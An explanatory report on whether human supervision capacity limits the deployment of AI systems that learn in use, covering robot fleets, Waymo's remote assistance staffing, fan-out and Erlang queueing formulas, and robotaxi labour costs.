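# Human supervision capacity as a limit on deploying AI systems that keep learning

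## Systems that learn in use, and what their supervisors do

Some AI systems keep learning after they are deployed. Robot fleets retrain on their operators' corrections, robotaxi companies build new driving software from road data, and software agents accumulate notes that change how they handle later jobs. People watch these systems, step in when they fail and check what they have learned. Supervision capacity is the hours of competent human attention available for this work in a given period. Some people argue that it limits how many such systems developers can deploy and how much those systems may do alone.

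The company Ultra runs robots that pack online orders at its customers' warehouses across the United States. When a robot fails at an order, someone on Ultra's remote team takes over and makes sure the order is right. Data from the takeover helps train the next version of the model, which then runs on the rest of Ultra's fleet. Physical Intelligence (2026), which builds the model, published Ultra's account of this process with a video of one full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that figure is a share of working time, people were in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour day.

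In what follows, a robot's policy is the learned program that turns what it senses into actions. An intervention is any act by which a person changes what a running system does, whether by taking over, correcting it, advising it or stopping it. Supervision is all the human work that keeps a deployed system acceptable, including interventions. Learning in deployment means that a system's behaviour changes because of what happens in real use, whether through new weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts), stored memory or frequent retraining.

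### What changes, and when

A conventional factory robot arm is a fixed system. It does not learn, and it repeats its program until a specialist rewrites it. Fixed systems can still need people. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes interventions during learning, which improve the policy, from interventions during execution, when a robot can ask for help but its policy no longer changes. MIT EECS's *Robotic helper making mistakes?* describes a method for intervening during execution, built by researchers at MIT and NVIDIA. In its kitchen example, if the robot's gripper is about to miss a soapy bowl, the user can point to the bowl on a screen or nudge the arm, and the robot adjusts without retraining. The underlying model does not change, so the next miss may well need another nudge.

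Like Ultra's packing robots, Weave Robotics' laundry-folding robot improves only when it receives a new model. It has shipped to homes and businesses in California since February 2026, according to New Atlas' *$8,000 robot is ready to take over all laundry and bed-making duties*. Weave's remote specialists take control for five to ten seconds at a time to fix a fold. Physical Intelligence has used Weave's data to train its model.

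Robotaxis work the same way, although the language around them can suggest otherwise. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes the company's driving software as "constantly learning". The learning happens at the company, and the individual car does none of it on the road. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets out the cycle:

1. An AI model called the Critic goes through driving logs and flags poor behaviour.
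2. Waymo generates better alternatives for those moments and trains the driving model on them.
3. The new version goes through simulation, where the Critic checks that the problems have gone.
4. Waymo releases it only after its safety framework confirms "the absence of unreasonable risk".

Waymo applies twelve acceptance criteria before any safety-relevant update, and then has to release the software to its fleet. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, shows that Waymo needed two weeks, from 16 to 29 June 2026, to update its driverless fleet in a recall of 3,871 vehicles. Between releases, a car that misreads a lane closure keeps driving with the same software, although Waymo updates its maps continuously.

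In other systems, the weights change while the robots are at work. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, including restocking grocery shelves and brewing tea, in *Learning while Deploying*. The robots uploaded each attempt to a central learner, including any part where a human had taken over, and the learner sent a revised policy to the whole fleet every 50 training steps. A four-hour session yielded about 60 robot-hours of experience. Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a similar loop with a single two-armed robot in *Training in Deployment*. Their system published new weights after every five successful episodes, and the robot adopted them only between episodes so that no episode mixed two versions of the policy.

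Both of these were research trials. Outside robotics, commercial advertising and recommendation systems have long adjusted their weights as new clicks arrive, though nobody stands by to take over from them. Some commercial robots may also update their weights in use. The Robot Report's *Reimagine Robotics emerges from stealth with robots that ‘learn on the job’* (2026) describes factory robots that workers teach by demonstrating a task and correcting mistakes on the spot. Reimagine says that this cut the time to prototype and test a new behaviour from about a day to about ten minutes. It is unclear from the article whether a correction changes the robot's weights or is stored in some other form.

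Finally, an agent's behaviour can change while its weights stay the same, because its memory or stored instructions grow. OpenAI's ChatGPT can save facts about a user and draw on them in later conversations. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code reads a file of standing instructions when it starts work on a project. If a programmer tells such an agent to run the tests before every commit, and the agent writes that down, it behaves differently from the next session onwards. No training run takes place, the model's developer may never learn of the change, and any supervision comes from the user.

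These categories overlap. A coding agent with a growing memory also gets new model versions from its developer, and a robotaxi with fixed driving software still reads a changing map. The distinction is useful mainly because it shows where a person could examine a change before it takes effect. People can review a new version before its release, but they may have no such opportunity when an agent edits its own notes in the middle of a job.

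### The jobs of a supervisor

"Supervision" bundles together several kinds of work that need different skills and come at different moments:

- Monitoring: watching a system at work in order to notice trouble.
- Intervention: changing what it does while it runs.
- Approval: permitting an action before the system takes it, as when a software agent asks before deleting files.
- Labelling: recording whether an attempt succeeded, or what the right action would have been.
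- Resetting: returning the machine or its surroundings to a state from which it can work again.
- Checking updates: establishing that a changed system is still good enough to run.

Resetting a robot often takes effort. Hoque and colleagues distinguish soft resets, which happen without help (a fresh bin arrives on an assembly line), from hard resets, which require a person because the robot has damaged itself or is stuck at the side of the road. A robot that needs a hard reset produces nothing until someone comes.

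A system can need very little of one kind of supervision and a great deal of another. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports a run in which 96 robots practised packing phones and accessories into boxes while a shared policy learned from their attempts. The starting policy had come from human demonstrations and corrections, but people supplied neither during the run. The robots learned from their own successes, and their failures determined which of those successes got the most practice. The fleet therefore needed no supervision when measured by interventions that supplied training data.

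The fleet of 96 robots still needed people all day. Operators judged whether each attempt had succeeded, watched for danger and reset the scenes. The robots made 9,834 attempts between 10:37 and 18:30, but all of them stood still from noon to one o'clock while the operators were at lunch. Outside that hour the fleet completed about 24 attempts a minute, with only about 65 robots executing at any one time. Faults took up only 1.3% of robot time, so most of the idleness had other causes, probably waiting for resets. The method removed the most skilled job, demonstrating the right movement by remote control, but left the repetitive ones.

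In the trial by Gu and colleagues, the operator takes over with a virtual-reality controller whenever the robot needs it, then confirms at the end of each episode whether the task is complete. Only episodes confirmed as successful enter the training data. The operator therefore has to monitor, intervene and label for a single robot. At Waymo, software has taken over much of the labelling and some of the monitoring. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes automatic labellers that sort the fleet's data, and a Critic that examines millions of road miles a week so that engineers can concentrate on the hardest cases. People still have a prominent role in checking updates, with a Field Safety Committee and a Safety Board reviewing problems and deciding on restrictions and recalls.

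The supervisors' jobs also grow at different rates. Twice as many robots doing the same work need roughly twice as many resets and outcome labels. The work of checking updates depends more on the number of versions, so one thorough review can cover thousands of identical cars. But if ten thousand copies of an agent each add to their own memory, they become ten thousand slightly different systems, and a check of one copy covers only that copy. A policy whose live weights change every 50 training steps also goes through far more versions than any committee could review.

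### Why learning changes the calculation

When a person corrects a fixed system, they repair one situation, and the same situation will need the same repair next month. If the system learns, the correction is also training data, so an hour spent on it today may save hours later across every robot that shares the policy. Robohub's *Interactive fleet learning* (2023), a popular account of the Berkeley work behind *Fleet-DAgger*, predicts that supervision will "taper off over time" for this reason. Some commercial evidence supports the idea. Weave found that interventions per laundry load fell by half once the model's training included Weave's own data.

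This makes supervision partly an investment, which complicates measuring its cost. A company that staffs generously in its first year might be inefficient or might be reducing its later need for supervision, and that year's payroll would look the same either way. Cutting supervision early could also cost more than it saves if the missing corrections are the ones the policy most needed.

Learning also creates work for supervisors, because each change can undo something that people had already checked. Waymo's cars began to pull away from stopped school buses only after an August 2025 software release changed how they predict what other road users will do, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). An old test of a fixed system can remain valid as long as the system's surroundings stay the same, but supervisors have to reapprove a learning system after each change or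 rely on evidence about an earlier version.

### The bottleneck argument

The claim that supervision capacity limits deployment rests on four premises:

1. Systems that learn in deployment need human attention while they are in use.
2. Competent attention is scarce and costly.
3. Nothing cheaper can replace it.
4. When it is missing, developers hold deployment back.

If all four premises hold, the supply of supervisors limits how many learning systems can be at work, or how much developers let them do alone. Technical papers use parts of this argument as motivation. *Learning from Fleet Experience*, for instance, describes how hard it is to expand the capacity to monitor and correct robots in step with their activity. But the premises concern machines, labour, substitutes and the conduct of companies, and any one of them can fail while the other three hold.

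Total demand for human attention is the number of systems multiplied by the hours each one requires. If a fleet doubles while the hours per robot halve, the same staff can run it. The robots still need attention, but that need does not limit deployment. Demand rises only if the fleet grows faster than the hours per robot fall. This could also differ between jobs, with interventions falling while resets increase in proportion to the fleet.

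Whether supervisors are scarce depends on the skill the work requires. Many people could learn the ten-second task of straightening a folded shirt by remote control, but far fewer can judge whether a new release of driving software is safe. A shortage of one kind of supervisor does not imply a shortage of the other. Wages, training time and tolerable working hours also affect how quickly an employer can hire.

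Tools such as Waymo's Critic and automatic labellers are already replacing human supervisors in some jobs. The premise that human supervision capacity limits deployment would fail if such tools could do everything supervisors now do at acceptable quality. It would survive in a narrower form if people had to check each tool, because their attention would still be scarce. A tool can also direct a supervisor's attention to the few machines that need it, rather than replace the supervisor. *Genie Centurion* (2025) does this with a module that predicts whether a robot has completed its task and calls for a person selectively, so that one operator can oversee several robots.

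The last premise of the bottleneck argument is that companies will hold back deployment when they have too few supervisors, even if nothing has visibly gone wrong. Waymo held back over a known fault in spring 2026, when it restricted freeway driving after its cars had entered construction zones. It began to resume freeway service on 25 June, with new software and more scope for remote staff to help. A developer whose only problem is a shortage of supervisors could also wait, but it could instead give each supervisor more machines, check updates less thoroughly, or let the system act without asking. The number of deployed systems would then keep rising despite the shortage.

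## How many systems one person can supervise

A developer that is short of supervisors can give each of them more systems, but this works only up to a point. Fan-out is the number of systems one person can supervise at once with acceptable results. It depends mainly on the intervention rate and the handling time. The intervention rate is how often a system needs a person, per operating hour, mile or task. Handling time is how long one intervention occupies that person, including the time it takes to understand the situation.

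### From neglect time to fan-out

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich used a simple robot to explain how autonomy saves human attention. The robot drives in whatever compass direction a person gives it until it meets an obstacle, then stops and waits. After giving a direction, the person can do something else for a while, but on average the robot's progress declines the longer they ignore it. The robot's neglect time is how long they can ignore it before its progress drops below an acceptable minimum.

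The person then has to spend some time getting the robot going again. If it can run alone for 12 minutes and each interaction takes 3, the robot needs 3 minutes in every 15, or 20% of one person's time. One person could therefore keep five such robots working. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, give the general rule:

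fan-out ≤ (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

The division gives the number of other robots the person can serve while the first one runs alone (here 12 ÷ 3 = 4), and the "plus one" is the first robot. Interaction time means nearly the same thing as handling time above.

If Ultra's figure of 96.4% autonomy is a share of working time, each of its packing robots needs an operator for 3.6% of that time, so one operator can supervise at most 27 robots.

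The rule gives only a ceiling because it leaves out a lot. Crandall and colleagues derive it for identical, independent robots, meaning that no robot can do another's job or affect how well another performs. For mixed teams they propose a different test: each robot's neglect time must be long enough for the person to serve all the others. One robot that needs frequent attention can make a whole team fail this test. Suppose nine robots can run alone for an hour, but a tenth can run alone for only five minutes. If every interaction takes one minute, serving the other nine takes nine minutes, which is too long for the tenth. The test seems too strict here, since the person could return to the tenth robot between serving the others.

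Fan-out also depends on what performance counts as acceptable. Suppose the supervisor in the first example tolerates worse performance and leaves each robot alone for 18 minutes instead of 12. The ceiling rises from five robots to seven, although the robots are no more capable. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down has a similar effect, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. A high fan-out alone therefore doesn't show whether a company has good robots or low standards.

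Interaction time also varies. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into four parts: choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and expressing the plan as commands. The first two get harder as robots are added, which lengthens the interactions that the rule treats as constant. They suspect that regaining context is the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots become. Interaction time is hard to measure because nobody can observe when a person starts thinking about a robot. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, therefore measure fan-out and the robots' activity time, and calculate interaction effort from them.

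### Waiting, and noticing late

While one robot has the supervisor's attention, another may be standing still. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add this lost time to the rule:

fan-out ≤ neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each robot in the first example waits 3 minutes before its 3-minute interaction, the ceiling falls from five robots to three.

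Cummings and Mitchell separate two causes of waiting. A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. To measure both, they asked 12 people, most of them military officers or cadets, to supervise four simulated drones on a mission to attack targets. Each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected changes of plan and one with 13.

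Unnoticed problems caused by far the longest delays, averaging 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds in the queue and 82 seconds to deal with a drone once the operator had selected it. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waiting times from the busier session into the rule, predicted capacity fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the operators' software. The 36% drop came with the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

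Only three people used each version of the software, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap between unnoticed problems and queues is large enough to take more seriously. One version, which warned operators about busy periods ahead and recommended schedule changes, backfired because some operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones.

Many current robots call for help, which should remove much of the delay from unnoticed problems, but only for failures that the robot detects. If a packing robot puts the wrong item in a box and records a success, a person still has to notice the mistake.

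A supervisor's workload also has a limit. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were working more than 70% of the time. Five robots that each need 20% of a person's time would leave no breaks. Three would take up 60%, so three is again the more realistic number.

### Why the average is not enough

The basic rule works best if robots need help one at a time. In practice, two may get stuck in the same minute and none in the next ten, so a team that is large enough on average will often be too small. The Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang studied this problem for telephone exchanges about a century ago. *Beyond safety drivers* (Hampshire, Bao and colleagues, 2020) applies his formulas to people who support driverless cars remotely.

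Suppose each vehicle in a fleet of 100 needs help once an hour, and each request takes an operator two minutes. That makes 200 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep 3.33 operators busy on average, or one for every 30 vehicles. The fan-out rule gives the same answer. Each vehicle runs alone for 58 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help, so one person can supervise at most (58 ÷ 2) + 1 = 30 vehicles.

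The Erlang C formula gives the chance that a request has to wait. Let *a* be the average number of busy operators and *c* the number on duty. Then:

P(wait) = W ÷ (W + S)

W = (aᶜ ÷ c!) × c ÷ (c − a)

S = 1 + a + a² ÷ 2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹ ÷ (c − 1)!

The mean wait, counting requests that get an answer immediately, is P(wait) × handling time ÷ (c − a). The formula holds if requests arrive independently and at random, any operator can take any request, and handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short cases and a few long ones. With five operators, W is about 10.3 and S about 21.2, so roughly a third of requests have to wait. The results for three team sizes are:

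| Operators | Vehicles per operator | Time busy | Requests that wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 83% | 66% | about 2 minutes |
| 5 | 20 | 67% | 33% | about 24 seconds |
| 6 | 17 | 56% | 15% | about 7 seconds |

Four operators are enough under the fan-out rule, but about one request in eight then waits more than five minutes, compared with one in 200 with five operators. Five is also the smallest team that stays below the 70% limit. A sixth operator cuts the average wait by another 17 seconds, which might matter for a car in traffic but would hardly matter for a robot folding shirts.

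The team of four also has very little margin for error. If handling takes 2.4 minutes instead of 2, perhaps because operators need longer to understand each scene, all four are always busy and the queue keeps growing.

Snow, a new service area or a bad software update could double requests to 200 an hour. Four operators can handle 120 requests an hour, five can handle 150 and six 180, so all three teams would fall behind, and in the model their queues grow without limit. A real queue would level off, because a stopped vehicle makes no new requests. With four operators, this would happen when about 40 of the 100 vehicles were stopped, each waiting around 18 minutes for an answer. A company could therefore run a fleet well for months before a seemingly modest change left it short of operators.

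### Large pools and common failures

Bigger teams need proportionally less spare staff. Suppose a company runs ten of these 100-vehicle fleets. With five operators for each fleet, it needs 50 people, and the mean wait is 24 seconds. If it combines the operators into one team that can help any of the 1,000 vehicles, it needs only 36 people for a mean wait of about 25 seconds. This reduces its staffing from 50% above what the average load requires to 8% above.

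This works because independent peaks partly cancel out. The number of operators a fleet needs at a given moment typically varies by about the square root of its average. If the average is 3.33 operators, the variation is about 1.8, more than half the average. If it is 33.3, the variation is about 5.8, or 17%. The number of spare staff therefore has to grow roughly with the square root of the workload.

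Hampshire and colleagues' estimates for American cities show this effect. They assume that a tenth of all vehicles are driverless, that each request for help takes ten minutes, and that all remote drivers are busy for no more than one request in 1,000. New York has about 17 times as many miles driven as Buffalo but needs only eight times as many remote drivers, 103 compared with 13. The absolute numbers deserve less weight than the comparison because they rest on 2018 reports of how often test cars dropped out of automated mode, rather than on how often driverless cars would request help.

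Limits on human workload could remove most of the saving. In the pooled team of 36, each operator is busy 93% of the time. Keeping them below 70% would take 48 people, only two fewer than the ten separate teams need. The 70% figure comes from studies of supervisory control, where people follow several vehicles at once. Operators who take one short case after another may tolerate a heavier load. Pooling would still make waits much rarer, but it would probably reduce payroll by less than the formula implies.

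A more serious problem arises when many vehicles need help for the same reason. Hampshire and colleagues give the example of a fallen tree, where the first car to reach it asks for help and so do the cars behind it. A power outage that darkens a city's traffic lights, as happened in San Francisco in December 2025, causes the same problem on a larger scale. Because the requests are no longer independent, they peak together. When Hampshire and colleagues assume heavily clustered requests, with a variance four times the mean, their estimate of the remote drivers needed rises from 103 to 122 for New York and from 43 to 54 for Phoenix. An event that stops a large share of a fleet at once would cause a much larger surge than the one they model.

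Failures shared by many machines seem especially likely in fleets that learn. Hoque and colleagues define a robot fleet as a set of independent robots running the same policy. If that policy cannot handle an unlit junction, no car in the fleet can, whereas human drivers would react in different ways and some would get through. A bad update can also reach every machine quickly, as happened with the Waymo release that led cars to pull away from stopped school buses. A correction eventually reaches the whole fleet too, but too late to help cars that are already stuck.

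Large, efficient teams may cope worse with these events than small ones because they have less spare capacity per vehicle. Suppose that a tenth of the vehicles ask for help at the same moment, on top of the usual requests. The team of five can handle 50 extra requests an hour, so it clears its 10 in about 12 minutes. The pooled team of 36 can handle only 80 extra requests an hour, so it needs about 75 minutes to clear its 100. Both would recover somewhat faster in practice, since stopped vehicles make no further requests, but the pooled team would still be much slower.

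Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2025) prove in *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* that when requests come in large batches, spare staff must grow in proportion to the batch size, so adding staff in proportion to the square root of the workload is not enough. They also show that long waits can occur even when a team is idle most of the time. For example, 50 operators might have nothing to do all day until 100 vehicles stop at once. The operators are then busy for about four minutes, but half the vehicles have to wait. A manager who looked only at how busy the operators were would conclude that the team was far too large.

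The 2019 version of *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* applied this mathematics to remote support for self-driving cars. When a car is about to meet a situation it may not be able to handle, a computer simulates many ways the next few seconds could go and sends each one to a different operator, so that the car has a human answer ready for whichever of these futures occurs. One car in difficulty creates a batch of perhaps 100 to 500 one-minute tasks. Doubling the number of tasks per batch exactly doubled the staff required, but doubling the number of batches required less than twice the staff. Los Angeles, with about 2.1 times the driving of Minneapolis, needed 1.8 times the operators. Even with batches of 500, a fleet of 1,000 taxis needed no more than one operator per vehicle, the same number of people as putting a safety driver in every car.

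How much these peaks limit deployment depends on what happens while a machine waits for a supervisor. If a packing robot pauses, some orders are late, so its owner can hire enough supervisors for an ordinary day and accept occasional delays. A driverless car that stops may block a junction or an ambulance, so its operator has to pay supervisors who are idle most of the time, find a safe way for cars to wait, or run fewer cars.

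### Passing up only the hard problems

Firms made up entirely of people have a similar structure. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, models a firm whose workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest up to specialists. This saves the expense of teaching every worker about rare cases. In the simplest version of the model, each problem that a worker passes up takes a specialist the same amount of time. The number of workers that one specialist can support is then:

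1 ÷ (problems passed up per worker per hour × hours per problem)

For the 100-vehicle fleet, this is 1 ÷ (1 × 1/30), or 30 vehicles. The calculation is another form of the fan-out rule and has the same weakness of relying on averages.

The economic model also describes which problems reach the supervisor. If robots learn to solve half of the problems they used to refer to the supervisor, one person can supervise twice as many robots, provided that each request takes the same time to handle. Requests may take longer, however, because robots will tend to learn the common, easy problems first and leave the supervisor with the unusual ones. If each vehicle asks for help half as often but each request takes four minutes instead of two, one person can still supervise only 30 vehicles, and that person may need to be more skilled.

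A firm can also have several layers of specialists. If the operators of the 100-vehicle fleet pass one request in ten to an engineer, who needs 20 minutes for it, that adds 200 minutes of work an hour, so the fleet needs as many engineers as operators on average. A company with plenty of applicants for operator jobs could still be unable to expand because it cannot hire enough engineers. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) reviews work that uses such models to study wages, the growth of firms and offshoring. Empirical research on the models was still young at the time, but it had confirmed many of their main implications. This literature is about human organisations, and robot fleets differ from them in at least two ways.

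Human workers have to learn separately, so a firm gains little by teaching thousands of them about a problem that each will meet once in a career. Robots that share a policy need to be taught the solution only once. As a fleet grows, rarer problems become worth teaching, which should raise fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise. However, every robot in the fleet also has the same gaps in its knowledge.

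The other difference is that the workers in Garicano's model know when a problem is beyond them. A robot that fails to recognise its mistake won't request help. Requests could therefore fall because the policy has improved or because it has become worse at detecting its failures. Either would look like higher fan-out to a company that counted only requests.

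## What robotaxi fleets show about staffing and cost

Waymo's published staffing figures let us replace the previous section's invented fleets with a real one. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time as of 17 February 2026. The fleet of 3,000 vehicles drove over four million miles and provided more than 400,000 rides a week.

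In remote assistance, a person elsewhere answers a vehicle's question or advises it, without driving it. Waymo's agents respond to requests from cars rather than watching them for trouble. When a car meets something ambiguous, it sends a request, an agent replies within seconds on average, and the car decides whether to follow the advice. The agent then takes the next request, which can come from any car. Waymo described this process to US Senator Edward Markey, who had asked seven companies about their remote staff. The published replies, which open with a letter from the truck developer Aurora (2026), are probably the best public source on how companies organise this work.

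### What one agent supports

Seventy agents for 3,000 vehicles is about 43 vehicles per agent. Keeping 70 desks staffed around the clock takes 11,760 agent-hours a week, so each agent-hour supported about 34 rides and 340 miles. If we assume an agent costs $30 an hour, remote assistance adds about $0.88 per ride. A taxi driver who earned the same $30 and gave two rides an hour would cost $15 per ride.

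About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, where wages are much lower. If those agents cost $10 an hour, the figure falls to $0.59 a ride.

The ratio of 43 cars per agent includes cars that are parked, charging or waiting for repairs. The fleet drives four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If a car averages 15 miles an hour while it is out, around 1,600 cars are driving at a typical moment, or 23 per agent. At 20 miles an hour, it would be 17 per agent.

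The ratio is also per desk rather than per person employed. Keeping 70 desks staffed for all 168 hours of the week takes 294 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays, training or breaks. Waymo therefore has about ten vehicles per agent employed. The same staffing can accurately be described as 43, about 20 or about 10 vehicles per agent.

The 70 agents do several jobs. For some requests they only check whether a car is empty or clean, while for others they find a path around an obstacle. The 70 also include an Event Response Team of senior staff who deal with collisions, talk to the police and arrange towing. Agents can answer only the kinds of request they are certified for, so the 70 are not quite the single pool that the queueing formulas assume.

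Waymo's reply to Markey describes the remote agents as "a relatively small portion" of the staff supporting the fleet. Waymo also relies on field crews, cleaners, mechanics, electricians and a rider support team that contacts passengers when a trip is interrupted. Only some of these other jobs count as supervision. One example is the field crews' work retrieving stranded cars, which is similar to a hard reset.

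The fleet has grown since February. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, put it at roughly 4,000 cars in October, with more than half a million paid rides a week. He cited a report by the news site Semafor that Waymo aims for 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. There seems to be no public count of agents from the same date. At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 agents on duty and roughly 2,000 on the payroll. That hiring looks manageable for a company that intends to add 16,000 cars, so the supply of agents is unlikely to limit Waymo's growth on ordinary days. Senior staff for the Event Response Team may be harder to find.

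### Why the companies' ratios cannot be ranked

Other companies' figures are older, vaguer or missing:

| Company | Date | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | February 2026 | 43 vehicles per agent | Agents on duty, whole fleet |
| Pony.ai | Early 2025 | 20 vehicles per operator | Remote operators; unclear whether parked cars count |
| Tesla | March 2026 | None given | Remote staff who can also drive a car at low speed |
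| Cruise | 2023 | 1.5 workers per vehicle | Apparently the wider operations staff |

The Pony.ai figure comes from an analysis by The AV Market Strategist, which Human Progress reproduced. Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, gave the ratio of 20 vehicles per operator on its earnings call for the first quarter of 2025 and hoped to reach 30 by the end of that year. The analysis compares the 20 with Waymo's 43 and concludes that Waymo is far ahead. However, if Pony.ai counts only the cars on the road, its ratio is about the same as Waymo's 17 to 23.

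Chinese regulators also long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles, partly because they feared job losses among taxi drivers. While that rule applied, a ratio from Pony.ai or from Baidu, another large Chinese robotaxi company, would have reflected the law more than the cars' need for help. Pony.ai's fleet had grown to 1,975 vehicles by 30 June 2026, according to AutoTechInsight's 2026 report on the company's second-quarter results. A fleet that size would need about 99 operators at the old ratio of one per 20 vehicles and 66 at the target of one per 30.

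Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, lost its permit after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and later closed. Guillaud (2026), in *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis*, recalls that Cruise had 1.5 workers for each taxi and that they stepped in every few miles. That works out to 0.67 vehicles per worker, compared with 43 at Waymo, a gap of more than sixtyfold. Much of that gap could come from counting cleaners and field crews at Cruise but only remote agents at Waymo. A fair comparison would need Waymo's total operations staff.

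Like Waymo's agents, Tesla's remote staff in Austin and Palo Alto take help requests from a queue, but they can also change a car's path and, as a last resort, drive it remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. Tesla's reply doesn't include staff numbers. Someone driving one car can't help another until they finish, so a company that relied heavily on remote driving would need more staff for the same number of requests.

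These ratios, like any measure of fan-out, also depend on how long a company lets its cars wait. The table's figures come without waiting times, except that Waymo says its average is "a matter of seconds".

### What the companies would not disclose

The intervention rate, or how often remote staff step in, would be more informative than any staffing ratio. Senator Edward J. Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox for it in letters on 3 February 2026. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) reports that all seven declined to disclose it.

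The companies gave several reasons for withholding their counts. May Mobility replied that the numbers could mislead because its rate keeps changing and companies have no standard way to count. Waymo called the figures a trade secret and argued that the raw number of requests is immaterial because its cars resolve the vast majority before an agent answers. These are good reasons not to rank companies by raw counts, but weaker reasons for withholding the counts, since a company could publish a number together with its definition.

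Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022, compared with about 6% now. This shows that the car got better at handling these obstacles relative to other tasks, but the total number of interactions could still have risen or fallen.

Data that Waymo must report in California has since provided some evidence on frequency. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 161,824 remote assistance stops in the third quarter of 2026, or about 4 for every 100 rides and 4.9 for every 1,000 miles. The state's regulator defines a "stoppage event" as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. If Hubbard's stops follow that definition, the count excludes requests that an agent answers in ten seconds.

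A rough calculation suggests that short requests make up much of the agents' work. If the California rate had applied to the whole fleet in February, four million miles a week would have produced about 19,600 stops, or one every 36 minutes for each agent. Agents usually reply within seconds, so stops alone would have left them with almost nothing to do. Either they also handle many short requests or Waymo keeps a lot of spare capacity, and probably both are true.

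The rate per mile was the same in the second and third quarters, but the rate per ride rose by about a fifth because Waymo's cars drove 18% more miles and gave 3% fewer rides. By the third quarter, the cars were driving 47.9% of their miles without a passenger. Empty cars can get stuck too, so a company can need more supervision per ride even though its cars are no worse at driving.

Markey's office also found that Waymo is the only one of the seven companies to use remote staff overseas. It objects that these agents hold Philippine rather than US driver's licences and that signals take longer to reach them, typically 250 milliseconds one way compared with 150 for agents in the United States. The extra tenth of a second would matter if the agents drove the cars, but it probably matters much less for advice that takes a person several seconds to give. Knowledge of local road rules seems the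 more serious concern, although Waymo says it trains its overseas agents on them.

The Philippine centres show that a company can hire routine remote assistants from a very large labour market. Waymo's Event Response Team handles complex cases from the United States, so hiring abroad has not removed a possible shortage of staff for that work. A law requiring all agents to work in the United States would raise costs, but the $0.88 estimate already assumes American-style pay for everyone.

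### Supervision beside the cost of the car

*Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services* (Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston, 2024) presents one of the few detailed models of what a robotaxi service costs to run. The researchers compared robotaxis with a traditional taxi service, using direct observation of working services, company and regulatory documents, and interviews with 27 experts. They found that robotaxis have lower operating costs than traditional taxis, but that labour remains a significant cost. Whether robotaxis could compete depended most on how many miles each car drives in a year and the share of its time in productive use.

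The model's costs are very sensitive to the number of vehicles per worker when that number is low, but companies reach economies of scale fairly quickly. Waymo's February figures make it easy to see why. If each car gives 19 rides a day, as Waymo's did, and an agent costs $30 an hour, the cost of remote assistance changes with the ratio as follows:

| Vehicles per agent on duty | Cost per ride |
|---|---|
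| 3 | $12.60 |
| 10 | $3.78 |
| 20 | $1.89 |
| 43 | $0.88 |
| 100 | $0.38 |

Moving from the old Chinese rule of three vehicles per operator to Pony.ai's 20 saves more than $10 a ride, while moving from Waymo's 43 to 100 saves 50 cents. Companies near the bottom of this table would therefore save little in wages by raising the ratio further, but a company at the top can hardly run a business until its cars need less help.

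Utilisation has a larger effect at that point. Suppose a car, with its sensors, insurance and depot space, costs $100 a day whether or not anyone rides in it. That is about $5.25 a ride at 19 rides a day, and about $7.90 if the car gives a third fewer rides. The difference is three times Waymo's estimated cost for remote assistance.

Most of the remaining labour is probably in cleaning, charging, maintenance, customer support and field response rather than remote assistance. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that a shift from taxis to robotaxis would cut frontline jobs by 57% to 76%, which leaves 24 to 43 jobs out of every 100. Waymo's 70 remote assistance agents would be about 4% of the drivers needed for the 1,600 cars that may be on the road at once, so unless Waymo is very unusual, remote assistance accounts for few of those jobs.

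Kaplan and Helveston published a follow-up study with Zoe Szajnfarber in 2026 on how automation changes a driver's work. It spreads some tasks over several jobs, combines others into new or larger jobs, and creates new work, as summarised in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026). A driver might notice a spilled drink, wipe it up and then avoid a closed road, but a robotaxi company may give those three tasks to three different people.

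Salvador also reports the International Energy Agency's finding that robotaxi rides remain more expensive than conventional ride-hailing in the United States and China, though the gap has narrowed. A driver can account for more than half the cost of a conventional taxi, but robotaxis need costlier hardware, more maintenance and control centres. The higher fares seem at odds with the lower operating costs in the 2024 model, but fares can differ from costs, and a model of a mature service may not describe companies that are still expanding.

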